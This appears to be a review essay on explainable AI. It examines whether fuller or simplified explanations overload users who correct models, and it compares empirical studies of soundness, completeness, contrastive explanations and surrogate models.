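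The full rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses. On these positions, people who received explanations did worse after training than before, and worse than people who learned by themselves. Ai and colleagues think these participants learned only part of the rule. The explanations closely followed the program's rules, so unfaithfulness was not the cause. This result supports the cognitive argument, because it shows that explaining the whole rule can do more harm than giving no explanation.

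The exact bounds are less certain. Ai and colleagues estimated them from how much of the three-move strategy participants could later describe in writing, which was about two clauses for people recruited online and four for students. They did not then test these estimates on new people. There were only 13 students, and the explanations did not significantly affect their performance. Three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses had also found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. Learning a strategy from an explanation may also demand more than checking whether a model used the right features.

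### Differences between users

Ghai and colleagues studied a task closer to explanatory interactive learning. They asked 36 people to help train a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve participants only provided labels, twelve saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was right, and twelve also saw an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the five most influential features, with another bar for the model's starting point before any feature's effect. Each participant labelled 20 examples for a new model and 20 for an almost fully trained one.

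Ghai and colleagues measured workload with two NASA-TLX questions on a five-point scale. For the new model, the average was 2.08 among people who only provided labels, 2.71 among those who saw predictions and 3.00 among those who also saw explanations. Compared with labelling alone, explanations significantly increased workload only for people who knew at least a little about AI. The researchers suggest that these people may have examined the explanations more carefully.

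Explanations also reduced satisfaction, but only among people with a low need for cognition, who are less inclined to engage in demanding thought. An explanation can therefore require more effort than someone is willing to give, even if they could understand it.

Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing explanations improved the labels of people who knew the task well enough to do well in practice trials, but worsened the labels of people who had done badly. Those who had done badly became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. This is an example of anchoring, in which a person's judgement moves towards a suggestion they have seen. Anchoring is a particular problem in interactive machine learning because people's judgements are used to correct the model.

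Ghai and colleagues found no significant effect of anchoring on the accuracy of the trained model. Each condition had only 12 people, so their comparisons between types of user rest on very few participants, and several of these results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The explanations also had a benefit, since people who saw them trusted the new model less than the almost fully trained one.

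Participants' comments suggest that even six bars can be hard to combine. In most of the useful feedback, participants asked for a change to the weights, usually the weight of a single feature. Six comments showed confusion about how the features led to the prediction. One participant objected that all the information pointed to a high income, but the model had predicted a low one. It did so because its starting point was strongly negative, which the chart showed but the participant had not taken into account.

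### Differences between tasks

The same explanation can be adequate for one task and too difficult to use for another. In the wine and mushroom study, people were less accurate at changing the network's classification than at predicting it. For wines, they succeeded in changing it in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. The simulation by Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggests that people with rules used the least accurate strategy, repeating an earlier change, in about 43% of trials. Users who correct a model also have to anticipate the effects of a change, so they may be worse at correcting it than their predictions of its output suggest.

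Task differences also appear outside experiments. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health with the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, most of them with ChatGPT. As signs of difficulty, they looked for users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request and users saying that a reply was confusing. Most of the replies answered ordinary questions rather than explaining how a model had reached an output, but they show how the demands of a text combine.

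In finance, users who wanted complex research had about twice the odds of repeating a request, after the researchers accounted for other differences between conversations. Those who wanted to learn about a subject had 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification of a confusing reply. Users looking up a simple fact had lower odds of both.

Users did not consistently have more difficulty with longer replies. In both finance and health, they repeated themselves slightly less often after longer replies. In finance, users asked for clarification less often after longer replies if the text had a low proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but more often if the proportion was high. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "complexity budget", in which a reader can cope with one demanding feature of a text if its other features are undemanding.

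The data cannot show that any feature of a reply caused the difficulty. People may repeat a request because the answer was wrong, and those who feel overwhelmed may leave without showing either sign.

Experimental evidence on length is also mixed. Wang and colleagues cite *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues, 2026) as finding that, when a language model's reasoning was wrong, people detected errors best with medium-length explanations. Friedman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that length alone did not reliably improve accuracy. People did better when the explanation was correct, and incorrect explanations often led them into the same errors. Shortening an explanation may therefore do more harm than leaving it long if the shorter version is false.

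### Whether a model's inference is too complex to take in

These experiments do not support a fixed threshold for overload. Ai and colleagues come closest to providing one, but their estimates differ between online participants and students. A limit on the number of rules or features would also not account for the differences that Narayanan and colleagues found between explanations with the same content.

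Some models are too large for anyone to take in. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that a decision tree with 5,000 nodes could be as interpretable as one with five, and nobody could work through every weight in a large neural network during a debugging session. But a model with a complicated mechanism can still be easy for people to predict.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict an algorithm's behavior, using 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how the algorithm worked. After practicing with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

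Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its underlying concept readily comes to mind, compact if people can think of its behaviour as a single concept, and aligned if it applies that concept the same way the user does.

Participants predicted 85% of rankings correctly for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. The predictable algorithms included one that used a large language model to rate the quality of writing. The unpredictable ones included one that counted first-person pronouns, which few people thought to look for. The amount of computation an algorithm used was therefore a poor guide to how well people could predict its rankings.

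This weakens the first step of the cognitive argument if users only need a functional mental model, which tells them what to expect from a system. The finding is less reassuring if they need to correct what the model bases its predictions on. About 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of rankings correctly even though their idea of the algorithm had little or nothing in common with how it worked. Similarly, someone could correctly predict the wolf classifier's labels without realising that it was responding to the snow.

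Whether a model's inference is too complex to take in therefore depends on the user, the task and the form of explanation. It is most likely to be too complex when the user must understand several interacting reasons, because better presentation cannot remove that intrinsic load. Familiar concepts may help least early in interactive training, when the model still makes many mistakes and so does not apply those concepts as the user would. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, people could predict a ranking by number of likes, but their accuracy fell to just over 60% when the researchers added random noise to the counts.

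## Whether fuller explanations overwhelm people

The second step of the cognitive argument is that an explanation must be simplified to avoid overwhelming the user. If so, people should understand a model best when its explanation is moderately detailed, and less well as more detail is added. Kulesza and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it in the experiment they reported in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, the 2013 paper that introduced the distinction between soundness and completeness.

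### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues built a program that recommended songs. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each named five artists they would like on a playlist. The program found the 15 users of the music site Last.fm, out of about 200,000, whose listening best matched the list, and picked 20 other artists they often played. It then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, which voted on whether the participant would like each song. The trees used features such as tempo, loudness and energy. The program built each tree from a different random selection of songs, a technique called bagging.

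The researchers varied soundness by changing the explanation of why the program chose a song. The soundest version described the 100 trees and showed four of them. For a less sound version, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the votes of the 100 and presented it as the program's reasoning. For the least sound version, they did the same with a "stump", a tree that uses only one feature, so a participant might read that the program had picked a song for its danceability alone. They varied completeness by adding or removing other information.

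| Version | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Program's confidence | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | One feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Every version also included a full list of the features available to the program. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs with the explanations on paper beside them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it. To score mental models, the researchers counted each person's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

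In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people with the sound and complete version achieved three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the sound and complete version to overload people so badly that they would stop attending to it, and the medium version to be the best compromise. Only people with the sound and complete version correctly described how the program selected songs. The best score was 8.4, so nobody understood the program perfectly.

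The scoring partly explains why the medium version did so badly. The researchers marked it wrong to say that the program followed a single path through a decision tree, which is what the medium explanation showed. Someone who understood that explanation perfectly could lose points by repeating it. The low scores are therefore evidence that the explanation was misleading, and possibly also that it was hard to follow. The medium version is still a poor compromise, because a user with a false picture of the model will try to correct the wrong thing.

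### Soundness or completeness alone

The sound but incomplete version produced some of the worst mental models, along with high perceived costs and low perceived benefits. People who saw either version of the 100-tree explanation expressed uncertainty or a need for more information an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others. One participant with the incomplete version said near the end that she was still trying to make sense of the sheet.

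Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the trees drew people's attention away from everything else. People in the two high-soundness groups looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those with the one-feature explanation. But one of the high-soundness groups received the sound but incomplete version, which did not contain the overview. If the average includes that group, it would be low regardless of what people were paying attention to.

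The complete but unsound version had the second-highest average score. It also had the best balance of perceived benefit against burden, more than three times as favourable as that of the medium version or the sound but incomplete one. The researchers estimated benefit by asking participants whether better recommendations would justify the time spent, and whether they would spend as long learning about another recommender. They estimated burden from the NASA-TLX ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration.

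However, people trusted this version least and gave it the three lowest trust ratings in the study. One participant could not understand why the program kept using loudness and never energy or anything else. Kulesza and colleagues also report that very low soundness increased mental demand. A simpler explanation can evidently take more effort, perhaps because people struggle to reconcile it with what they observe.

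Kulesza and colleagues recommend reducing soundness and preserving completeness when users do not think a full explanation is worth reading. This advice is risky for interactive machine learning because a listener who believes that loudness decides everything will correct the influence of loudness, even when the trees depend on several features together.

The more complete explanation also seems to have made participants less likely to assume that the program used information it did not have. Every participant assumed this at some point, for example by thinking that the program used the tone of the singer's voice, although all of them had the full list of features. This mistake is the opposite of the danger discussed earlier, that readers would take part of an explanation for the whole. When asked how far the explanations included every important detail, participants gave an average score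 of 13 out of 21, but those with the sound and complete version gave 18.

The researchers designed the study as a qualitative one, with only four or five people per version, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the pattern. Sessions also lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked for reasons after every song, so participants had to engage with sheets that someone at home might ignore. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can use a detailed explanation, but weaker evidence that they would choose to while correcting a model.

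### Preferring detail despite the effort

A more recent experiment found that detail did increase cognitive load. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people explanations of the data used to train AI systems, including how it was collected and what it contained. The explanations were either summaries or detailed, and they either showed everything at once or revealed information on demand, which is called progressive disclosure.

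The detailed explanations significantly increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them and felt they understood the systems better. Progressive disclosure made people feel they had learned more, but did not effectively reduce load. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) report that load with the detailed explanations averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, which they consider moderate. They saw no clear sign of excessive load.

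*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, on Anik's own website, reports that cognitive load was similar for summaries and for detailed explanations with progressive disclosure, and that participants preferred the summaries. The published paper contradicts both claims and is the better source for the results.

Professionals may want detail too. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who score sleep recordings for brief awakenings rated an AI assistant. Six preferred a medium level of explanatory detail, two preferred the detailed level, and nobody chose the brief one. None of them complained of too much complexity in their written comments.

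Preferences are poor evidence of understanding, though. Anik and Bunt warn of an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They tried to measure understanding by asking participants to list a system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also overlooked parts of the detailed explanations. Reading selectively reduces the load, so a moderate rating could mean that people coped with the whole explanation or that they skipped much of it.

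Other studies found that explanations made a task easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by choosing which to try next. All three explanation formats reduced the mental demand people reported, and two also reduced effort. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people with explanations reported a significantly lower load than those without, and took about the same time. An explanation takes effort to read, but it can save the effort of guessing why a system did something. Both studies compared explanations with no explanations, so they provide little evidence about how long an explanation should be.

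### Two explanations at once

The clearest signs of strain came from a study that combined two kinds of explanation. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people watch a program, called an agent, play a simple strategy game. None of the participants had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it received. At each of 14 decision points, it controlled a tank and had to attack an object in one of four parts of a map.

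One kind of explanation showed the rewards the agent expected from each action. The agent calculated a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is an action and each Q is an expected future reward, which is negative for harm to the agent's own side. The explanation displayed the six estimates for each of the four actions as bars, 24 in total. The bars showed the actual numbers the agent added up, rather than approximations. The other kind of explanation, saliency maps, highlighted the objects that changed the agent's estimates most when the researchers altered them.

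Participants saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. They predicted each action before seeing it and its explanation, and at the end they described how the agent worked. Only those who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither.

The bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and it still predicted such accidents after the random actions had stopped. The eight participants who noticed this had all seen the bars. People need to notice such flaws to correct a model, and a shorter explanation without the bars might not have revealed this one.

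The insight came at a cost. Among people who saw explanations, those with the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those with only the maps. Anderson and colleagues also estimated how much time pressure the combination should have caused if its effects simply added up:

expected pressure = pressure with maps + pressure with bars − pressure with neither

Subtracting the last term avoids counting the demands of the game twice. People with both explanations reported significantly more time pressure than this formula predicts. But they also had access to four rows of maps, while people with only the maps saw one row. Some of the excess may come from the additional maps rather than from having to combine two kinds of explanation.

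At three of the 14 decision points, people with both explanations predicted least accurately and people with neither predicted most accurately. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to combine several considerations and chose the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that people had too much information to process.

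The three results alone are weak evidence. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times on average even if the explanations made no difference. The participants' comments and the time pressure make overload more plausible. One person with both explanations found it confusing to work out the main factor from the maps and bars. If these people were overloaded, it was only for some tasks, since the same explanations helped them describe the agent. They had a limit of eight minutes for most decisions and might have coped better with more time.

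### Frustration with the model

Kulesza and colleagues counted frustration as a drawback of explanations, but people may be frustrated by what an explanation reveals rather than by the work of reading it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 people, in which a classifier sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw an explanation made up of three highlighted words. Some participants could not give feedback, some could correct or confirm labels, and others could name three words that the classifier should use.

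In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from only 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. Explanations significantly increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite, so people who saw explanations but could not respond to them had an especially bad experience. In the second experiment, training the classifier on 200 emails raised its accuracy to 94.4%, and explanations no longer significantly affected frustration.

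The explanations were equally short in both experiments, so their length cannot account for the difference. The weaker classifier often highlighted seemingly irrelevant words, which participants complained about. With the better classifier, some participants said they agreed with its reasons. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that their method tended to highlight ambiguous words when the classifier was weak, which may have added to the frustration.

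Interactive training often begins with a weak model, so users are likely to see its least sensible explanations when it most needs correction. A designer who treated users' frustration as overload might shorten the explanations and hide faults that users could have fixed. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend letting users give feedback instead. The opportunity to do so reduced frustration in the first of their two experiments, even though participants did not see the classifier change in either one and so did not know whether their feedback had worked.

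### When people think detail is worth the effort

The attention investment model helps explain how much effort people will put into understanding an explanation. Blackwell developed it in *First Steps in Programming* to explain why people automate a task or do it by hand. Someone with spelling errors in a document, for example, can correct each one manually or use search-and-replace. Search-and-replace takes more thought at first and might change the wrong words, but it could save a lot of work if the document is long.

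Blackwell's model measures costs and benefits in units of attention, which combine how hard someone concentrates with how long. The investment is the attention a person devotes to something in the hope of a reward. The pay-off is the attention they save later, and the risk is the probability that they will save none or even create more work. Kulesza and colleagues apply the model to explanations and predict that people will use a demanding one if they think the benefits outweigh the costs and risks.

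Suppose a user thinks an explanation has a 50% chance of helping them fix a recurring error, which would save ten minutes of refiling emails. The expected saving is then five minutes. If reading takes as much concentration as refiling, a two-minute explanation is worth reading, but a six-minute one would be worth reading only if the user thought the chance of success was above 60%. If the program does not let the user change anything, the saving is zero, and even the short explanation is worth reading only for some other reason, such as deciding whether to trust the program.

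This helps explain why the amount of detail poorly predicts what people will read. Kulesza and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bunt and others, which found that people with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very little interest in any kind of explanation. In the music experiment, a single percentage showed the program's confidence and took almost no effort to read, but only two participants mentioned it, once each. Participants looked at the much more demanding explanations of individual songs for almost every recommendation, although those were also the only sheets that changed from song to song.

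People act on the benefit they expect, which may differ from the one they would get. Finding out whether an explanation is useful also takes attention, which Blackwell compares to prospecting for gold. A long explanation could therefore put someone off before they reach the part that would have helped them. People can also read an explanation that turns out to help very little. After the hockey and baseball experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the classifier. Accuracy improved whether or not the participant had seen explanations, and the two improvements differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Perhaps people already knew which words distinguish the two sports, so reading the explanations added little to their corrections.

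### How much simplification the evidence supports

None of these experiments gave people a full account of a complex model. Even the sound and complete music explanation showed only four of the 100 trees. The experiments therefore don't show whether a truly complete explanation would overwhelm people, though one for a large neural network surely would. The second step of the cognitive argument still holds in that limited sense.

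People understood the program best with the version that gave them the four trees, the overview and all 15 similar listeners, so these results do not support making explanations as short as many designers do. The four trees were a simplification, but they came with the total number of predictions (100) and the number that were favourable, so readers knew they were seeing a sample. The single tree and the stump instead presented a different model as the real one.

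Higher load does not by itself show that an explanation should be shorter. Anik and Bunt measured a higher load but did not find that understanding had suffered, and in the strategy game, people given the most demanding explanation described the agent best. The noughts-and-crosses experiment by Ai and her co-authors is a clearer case of overload, because people who received the seven-clause rule played worse afterwards. They had to learn the rule and then use it without help, whereas the music listeners could keep the sheets in front of them and look back at earlier ones.

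## Ways to shorten an explanation and what each gives up

Some ways of simplifying an explanation leave out true information. Others replace the model's rule with an approximation, and a few change only the presentation. The choice can affect which correction a user makes.

Suppose the email that scored 90 in the earlier example was a genuine invoice from a new supplier. The user finds it in the spam folder, where the filter puts anything scoring 50 or more. They could add the supplier to the list of known senders, which would lower this email's score to 20 without changing how the filter treats other senders. They could also reduce the influence of links, which would get the invoice out of the spam folder but let in spam from unknown senders. A good short explanation should lead them to the first correction.

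### Keeping only the most influential features

Many explanation methods remove features from the input and measure how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 of them. Some give every feature a score, while others select a small set of influential features. A designer can also shorten a list of scores by keeping only the highest.

Covert and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. A counterfactual explanation, which shows how the input could change to alter the prediction, is easy to understand but reveals little about how the model depends on each feature. SHAP scores are more informative because they summarise the effects of removing many groups of features. But Covert and colleagues cite a user study in which people were less likely to understand charts of SHAP scores than simpler explanations. They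 warn that a complicated explanation can leave users with a false or limited sense of understanding.

How much a shorter list loses depends partly on how evenly the features share their influence. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes two common measures of the complexity of a list of feature scores. One is the smallest number of features with which the model still performs satisfactorily. The other is entropy:

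H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is a feature's share of the total importance. Entropy is low when one feature dominates. Three features with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while two features with equal shares have an entropy of 1 bit. The longer list is therefore simpler by this measure, and cutting it to one feature would lose less.

In the email filter, the sender and the link have scores of 40 each and "invoice" has a score of 0. Dropping "invoice" loses almost nothing, but there is no good reason to drop either of the others. If the designer has room for only one, a user who sees the link will probably reduce the influence of links, while a user who sees the sender will probably add the supplier to the known senders. Both explanations are sound, so the quality of the user's correction depends on an arbitrary choice by the designer.

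### Removing and grouping details

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, studied two ways to simplify explanations made of logical rules. Removal deletes a condition that does not help tell the cases apart. Clustering merges several conditions that lead to the same result.

In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it lives in water or in mud. Removal drops the spiky-leaves condition if all the flowers under consideration have spiky leaves. Grouping replaces the two habitats with a single condition, "water or mud".

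Saribatur and colleagues allow a simplification only if it meets this requirement:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

P is the set of rules, F is the facts about one case, AS is the set of solutions that follow from the rules and facts, and m is the simplification. Applying the simplified rules to the simplified facts must give the same result as applying the full rules to the full facts and then simplifying the solutions.

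The requirement covers only the cases the designer chose, so removal can still make the explanation wrong in other cases. For example, under the full rules a flower without spiky leaves has no scent, but under the simplified rules it has one if it needs water and has a large head.

Saribatur and colleagues tested the simplifications on just under 100 people, who learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of plant or fungus, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. People whose explanations used grouping, with or without removal, were significantly more accurate than those who saw full explanations. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

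The researchers conclude that removal reduced effort, because people who had both simplifications answered faster than those with grouping alone or with full explanations. But the 15 people who had only removal were not significantly faster than the other groups. The researchers timed people only while they classified new examples, so the results concern the effort of applying a rule rather than reading about it.

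Suppose the email filter's user reviews a batch of emails that all come from unknown senders. Removal would delete the sender, which is the same in every case, and "invoice", which has no effect. The explanation becomes "emails with a link score 90 and the others score 20". This is true of the whole batch, but the user, who has no reason to think the sender matters, would reduce the influence of links.

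Grouping works better here. An unknown sender and a link have the same effect on the score, so a designer can group them as "warning signs". An email scores 10 with no warning signs, 20 with one and 90 with both. If the explanation adds that nothing else affects the score, it still gives the full rule in fewer words. The user can see that removing either sign would rescue the invoice, and that adding the supplier to the known senders would remove one. Grouping keeps the explanation sound and complete, but only because the two features are interchangeable.

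### Answering "why this rather than that?"

People often want to know why a system did one thing instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses such questions to decide what to leave out of an explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. They follow rules that people have written, so explanations can draw on their actual reasons.

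In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card, which the kitchen requires, was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

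If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, Winikoff's method cuts the explanation to two parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The method arranges the agent's goals and actions in a tree and finds where the two actions diverge. It then drops the goals and conditions they share. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user already expected those actions.

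A contrastive explanation preserves soundness but gives up completeness, and the user's question determines what it leaves out. It can be much shorter than a full explanation. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, once full explanations had more than 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew.

Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But when participants compared the two directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.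 The study measured how well people thought they understood the systems but did not test whether they could predict or correct them.

A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one scenario, it explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone wondering about the timing would have wanted to know that. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the alternative used for the contrast.

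In the email filter, the alternative also determines which correction the user is likely to make, even when the explanations are equally true and equally short. If the user asks why the invoice scored 90 when a colleague's email with a link scored 20, the answer is that the filter does not know the supplier, so the user would add the supplier to the known senders. If they instead compare the invoice with a stranger's email that had no link, the answer is the link, so they would reduce the influence of links.

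### Fitting a model that is easier to read

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, simplify the model along with its explanation. They start with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

prediction = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A GAM that predicts house prices might have one curve for house size and another for the student-teacher ratio in local schools. Each curve is easy enough to read, but a model with 12 features has 12 curves to read.

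Abdul and colleagues estimate the effort of reading these charts by counting visual chunks. A new chunk starts wherever a curve switches between rising and falling, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. If a feature's effect is a straight line, the designer can show it as a line chart or as one bar in a shared chart.

The researchers calibrated the count by timing 305 people as they studied and memorised charts. Each chunk of a curve added 0.039 to the logarithm of reading time, each straight-line chart added 0.071, and each bar added 0.048, so showing a straight-line effect as a bar saved time. The statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time, so the count is a rough guide to effort.

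To make the curves smoother, the fitting program minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty:

Σ (y − prediction)² + λ Σ ∫ fᵢ″(t)² dt

The first sum covers the training examples, and y is each example's true value. The second adds up how sharply each curve bends. A higher λ gives smoother curves but usually less accurate predictions. The program also tries dropping the least informative features and replacing nearly straight curves with lines. The penalty acts on bending, not directly on the number of chunks, so the designer then uses the chunk count to choose among the resulting models.

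The charts still show everything the simplified model does, so the explanation remains sound and complete, though the model may be less accurate. If a designer instead used the simplified model to explain a more complex one, the explanation would lose soundness.

In a study of house-price predictions, Abdul and colleagues compared a full GAM, a COGAM model and a linear model shown with only bars. The COGAM model they chose was about as accurate as the full GAM, which made this a favourable case for COGAM. People read the COGAM charts faster than the GAM charts and remembered them better. With the charts in view, people with the full GAM were best at working out how the predicted price would change if a feature changed, followed by those with COGAM and then those with the linear model. Some participants struggled with the multiplication that the bars required.

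A user who wants to correct a model needs to answer such what-if questions, so the chart that is quickest to read may not be the most useful. Only about one in five people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test, which suggests that many users would struggle with any of the three charts.

### Spreading an explanation over several cases

Users can learn about a model over several cases. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) first gives people a rule for typical cases and later explains how unusual ones differ. Progressive disclosure instead reveals more detail about the same explanation, and Anik and Bunt found that it did little to reduce cognitive load.

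Bo and colleagues explain a model that predicts house prices. For typical houses, their rule multiplies each of four attributes by a fixed amount and adds up the results, with a constant adjustment. Living area, for example, counts for $95,000 per thousand square feet. For houses of 2,500 square feet or more, the reader adds another $120,000, giving $215,000 per thousand square feet. In general, the estimated price is:

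Σ (wᵣ + Δwᵣ) xᵣ

Here xᵣ is the value of an attribute, wᵣ is its basic amount and Δwᵣ is the adjustment for large houses, which is zero for typical houses. A penalty during training keeps the adjustments small and sets some of them to zero, so that people have less to remember.

These rules are surrogates, simpler models that imitate the complex one. Designers also use surrogates to save computing time. The rules lose some soundness even when the reader has seen both parts. Bo and colleagues measured the average difference between each explanation's estimated price and the model's prediction.

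| Type of explanation | Average difference |
|---|---|
| One rule for all houses | $68,400 |
| A basic rule with adjustments for large houses | $53,800 |
| Separate rules for typical and large houses | $48,500 |
| A new rule for each house | $32,400 |

In a study of 160 people, each participant learned from one of four types of explanation and tried to predict the model's price for 30 houses. Before seeing the explanation for a house, people who had learned one rule for all houses were off by an average of $270,100, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. Each prediction took about 47 seconds for people with one rule or with a basic rule and adjustments, and about 56 seconds for the other two groups.

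Learning the adjustments took less time than learning separate rules, but it did not significantly improve people's predictions or their memory of the rules. The most faithful explanations, which gave a new rule for each house, were less useful when people had to predict the prices of large houses before seeing an explanation. People seem to have found it hard to combine many individual rules into a general picture.

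Bo and colleagues chose the test houses from a set in which half were large, although large houses were a minority in the data. In ordinary use, someone could review many typical houses before seeing a large one. If they corrected the model before then, they would be relying on an incomplete explanation.

### Stepping through the explanation

A designer can also keep all the content and let the reader take it one step at a time. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model's solutions to school maths problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They presented the solutions as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays: highlighted text, code-like lines, or a graph of connected steps. All three displays had buttons for moving through the solution, colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem.

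Each of the 125 students judged ten solutions in one format. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to identify the incorrect step.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
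| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they give the same test statistic for time as for both accuracy measures, which suggests a reporting error.

Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The wrong step is harder to guess, so identifying it is better evidence that the displays helped. Since the displays added colours and summaries as well as buttons, the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from stepping through the solution.

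These displays reduce extraneous load without making the explanation less complete, but they do not make it more sound. The students read solutions with deliberately inserted mistakes, so they were checking the mathematics, not whether the text described how the model had reached its answer.

### False guesses about missing information

Readers may fill the gaps in an explanation with guesses. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw four types of explanation, all faithful, for simple models that predicted disease risk.

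For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be confirmed or refuted from it and one that could not. For example, a chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall did not show how much each one had influenced a particular patient's result.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right with a plot of how two features affected the prediction, 68% with the chart of overall importance, 53% with counterfactual explanations and 50% with a description of the model's structure. People did much worse when the explanation didn't give enough information. Counterfactual explanations produced the best results on these statements, but only 39% of participants recognised that they lacked the information. For two of the four explanation types, people who guessed wrongly were significantly more confident than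 those who recognised that they lacked information.

Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are especially likely to mislead. The two easiest types led to more false guesses than counterfactual explanations did, but not significantly more than the description of the model's structure, which people found harder to understand. That description covered the whole model, so giving people more information does not reliably prevent false guesses.

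A designer could list what an explanation leaves out, but the list might be too long to read. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misunderstanding of the first. In their example, a model predicts a high risk of heart attack, and feature scores show that cholesterol influenced the prediction most. The patient may wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation could add that the prediction would change if they lowered their blood pressure and exercised more. By itself, the counterfactual might suggest that cholesterol matters less than blood pressure and exercise, but the feature scores would correct that impression.

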